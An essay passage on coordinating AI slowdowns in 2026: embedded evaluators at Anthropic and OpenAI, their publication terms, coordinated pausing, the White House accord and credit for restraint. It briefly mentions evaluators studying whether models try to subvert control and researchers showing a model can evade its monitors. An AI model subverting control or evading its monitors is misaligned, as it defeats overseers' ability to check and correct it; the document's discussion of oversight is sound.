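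A team that breaks an agreement to publish jointly and publishes alone is easy to catch, but by then it has priority. Finding the rival is harder, because teams often don't know about each other. Joint publication also delays the faster team's result, and either team may slow down once it no longer fears losing. If the teams compare notes while they work, the second paper is a weaker check on the first.

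### Outside evaluators in AI companies

AI companies face an extra difficulty, because outsiders can't see whether a rival is being careful. In the two-lab example, a lab in the middle range should be careful only if it expects the same of its rival. Amodei's plan of September 2026 therefore starts with inspection. It borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier", already the title of an open letter that July, and proposed three steps:

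1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and thought they were key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company can take this step alone, as Anthropic did.

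The safety organisation Apollo Research argues for inside access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have often received a finished model shortly before its release. According to Apollo, tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss faults in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that covers only some uses of a model.

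On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A rival or legislator could use that figure to decide how urgent a slowdown is.

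OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert control, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

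These terms give evaluators narrower access than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that evaluators can't read staff messages on Slack and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

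The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI could therefore hide the details of a problem, but it would be hard for it to hide that something is missing.

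The companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, but protecting them weakens inspection. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* describes one proposal that would stop an evaluator placed at one company from working at another at the same time. That would prevent leaks but would also make it harder for any evaluator to compare two companies. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones.

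Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal are less likely to tell evaluators about hidden problems.

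### Agreeing on a slower pace

Evaluators can verify that developers have slowed down, but they don't make them slow down. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities should pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. Everyone would resume once adequate precautions were in place. As in the recombinant DNA pause, everyone would wait, so no one would gain a lead. A developer could cheat by testing its models too weakly to find dangerous abilities, so in one version of the scheme a single auditor tests every company's models.

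Amodei's waiting period is much easier to check than whether a model is safe enough, because an evaluator could look in the computer records for the date when researchers began using a new model to help build the next one. The company might still gain during the wait by using the model for other work that later helps its research.

If a new generation of models took six months, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen that time by about 8%, and a 90-day wait, the top of Amodei's recommended range, would lengthen it by about half. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the law he wants, which would also let the government block models it considered unsafe.

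In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and have a board committee review the audits. The accord set no limit on speed, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies met officials on 3 December and set the deadlines given in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

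| Proposal | Who must agree | State in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Each company | METR at Anthropic; four groups with narrower access at OpenAI |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | One company, or a legislature to bind them all | 14 days at Anthropic |
| Controls and audits under the accord | The six signatories | Auditors due by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
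| Common limits on pace in democracies | Companies and governments | An outline for a law |
| Limits that include China | Governments on both sides | An incident hotline with the US, but no limit |

Agreement is hardest to reach in the last two rows. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. Some American lawmakers think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

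Slowing down would also delay useful results. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up medicine. He still thought an extra year or two to make models safer would be worthwhile. Common limits could also protect today's leaders from new competitors. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, whose agency is investigating several AI companies, has warned them against using safety concerns to lobby for such protection.

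### Credit for holding back

If people admired care as much as they admire coming first, a race for prestige could make developers careful. The admiration needed may be modest. In the winner-take-all example, suppose a lab earned credit worth 2 whenever it was careful. Care would then be at least as good as haste whatever the rival did, and better with any more credit. A fine had to be ten times as large because a lab would pay it only if it won and then caused a disaster, whereas the lab would earn the credit every time it was careful. But observers would have to know which labs were careful, so evaluators would be useful here too.

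Some people have earned lasting credit for caution. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. Doctors elsewhere then found that it caused severe birth defects, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. But she was a regulator with no drug to sell, and people could see what had happened in countries that approved thalidomide. A developer that prevents a disaster everywhere cannot point to a comparison like that.

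Joseph Rotblat left the project to build the atomic bomb in 1944, once he learned that Germany was no longer a serious competitor. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, mostly for his decades of work against nuclear weapons. The prize came half a century after he left, too late to guide most careers, and the other physicists finished the bomb without him. Alberto reports that after Trump rejected a slowdown, Altman made a similar appeal, suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

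Computer security rewards care more quickly. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker privately and publishes the details after a repair or an agreed deadline, commonly 90 days. The maker's public notice usually names the finder. As in Breit's plan for the fission papers, the finder keeps the credit and only delays publication. The credit is also for discovering the flaw, and a discovery is much easier to recognise than restraint.

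The same approach could work for AI. Showing that a model can evade its monitors is a discovery, so the priority rule can reward the first researcher to do it, but it could also make her rush. Speed has already caused problems in safety work, though not because of rivalry. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had AI agents do much of their analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
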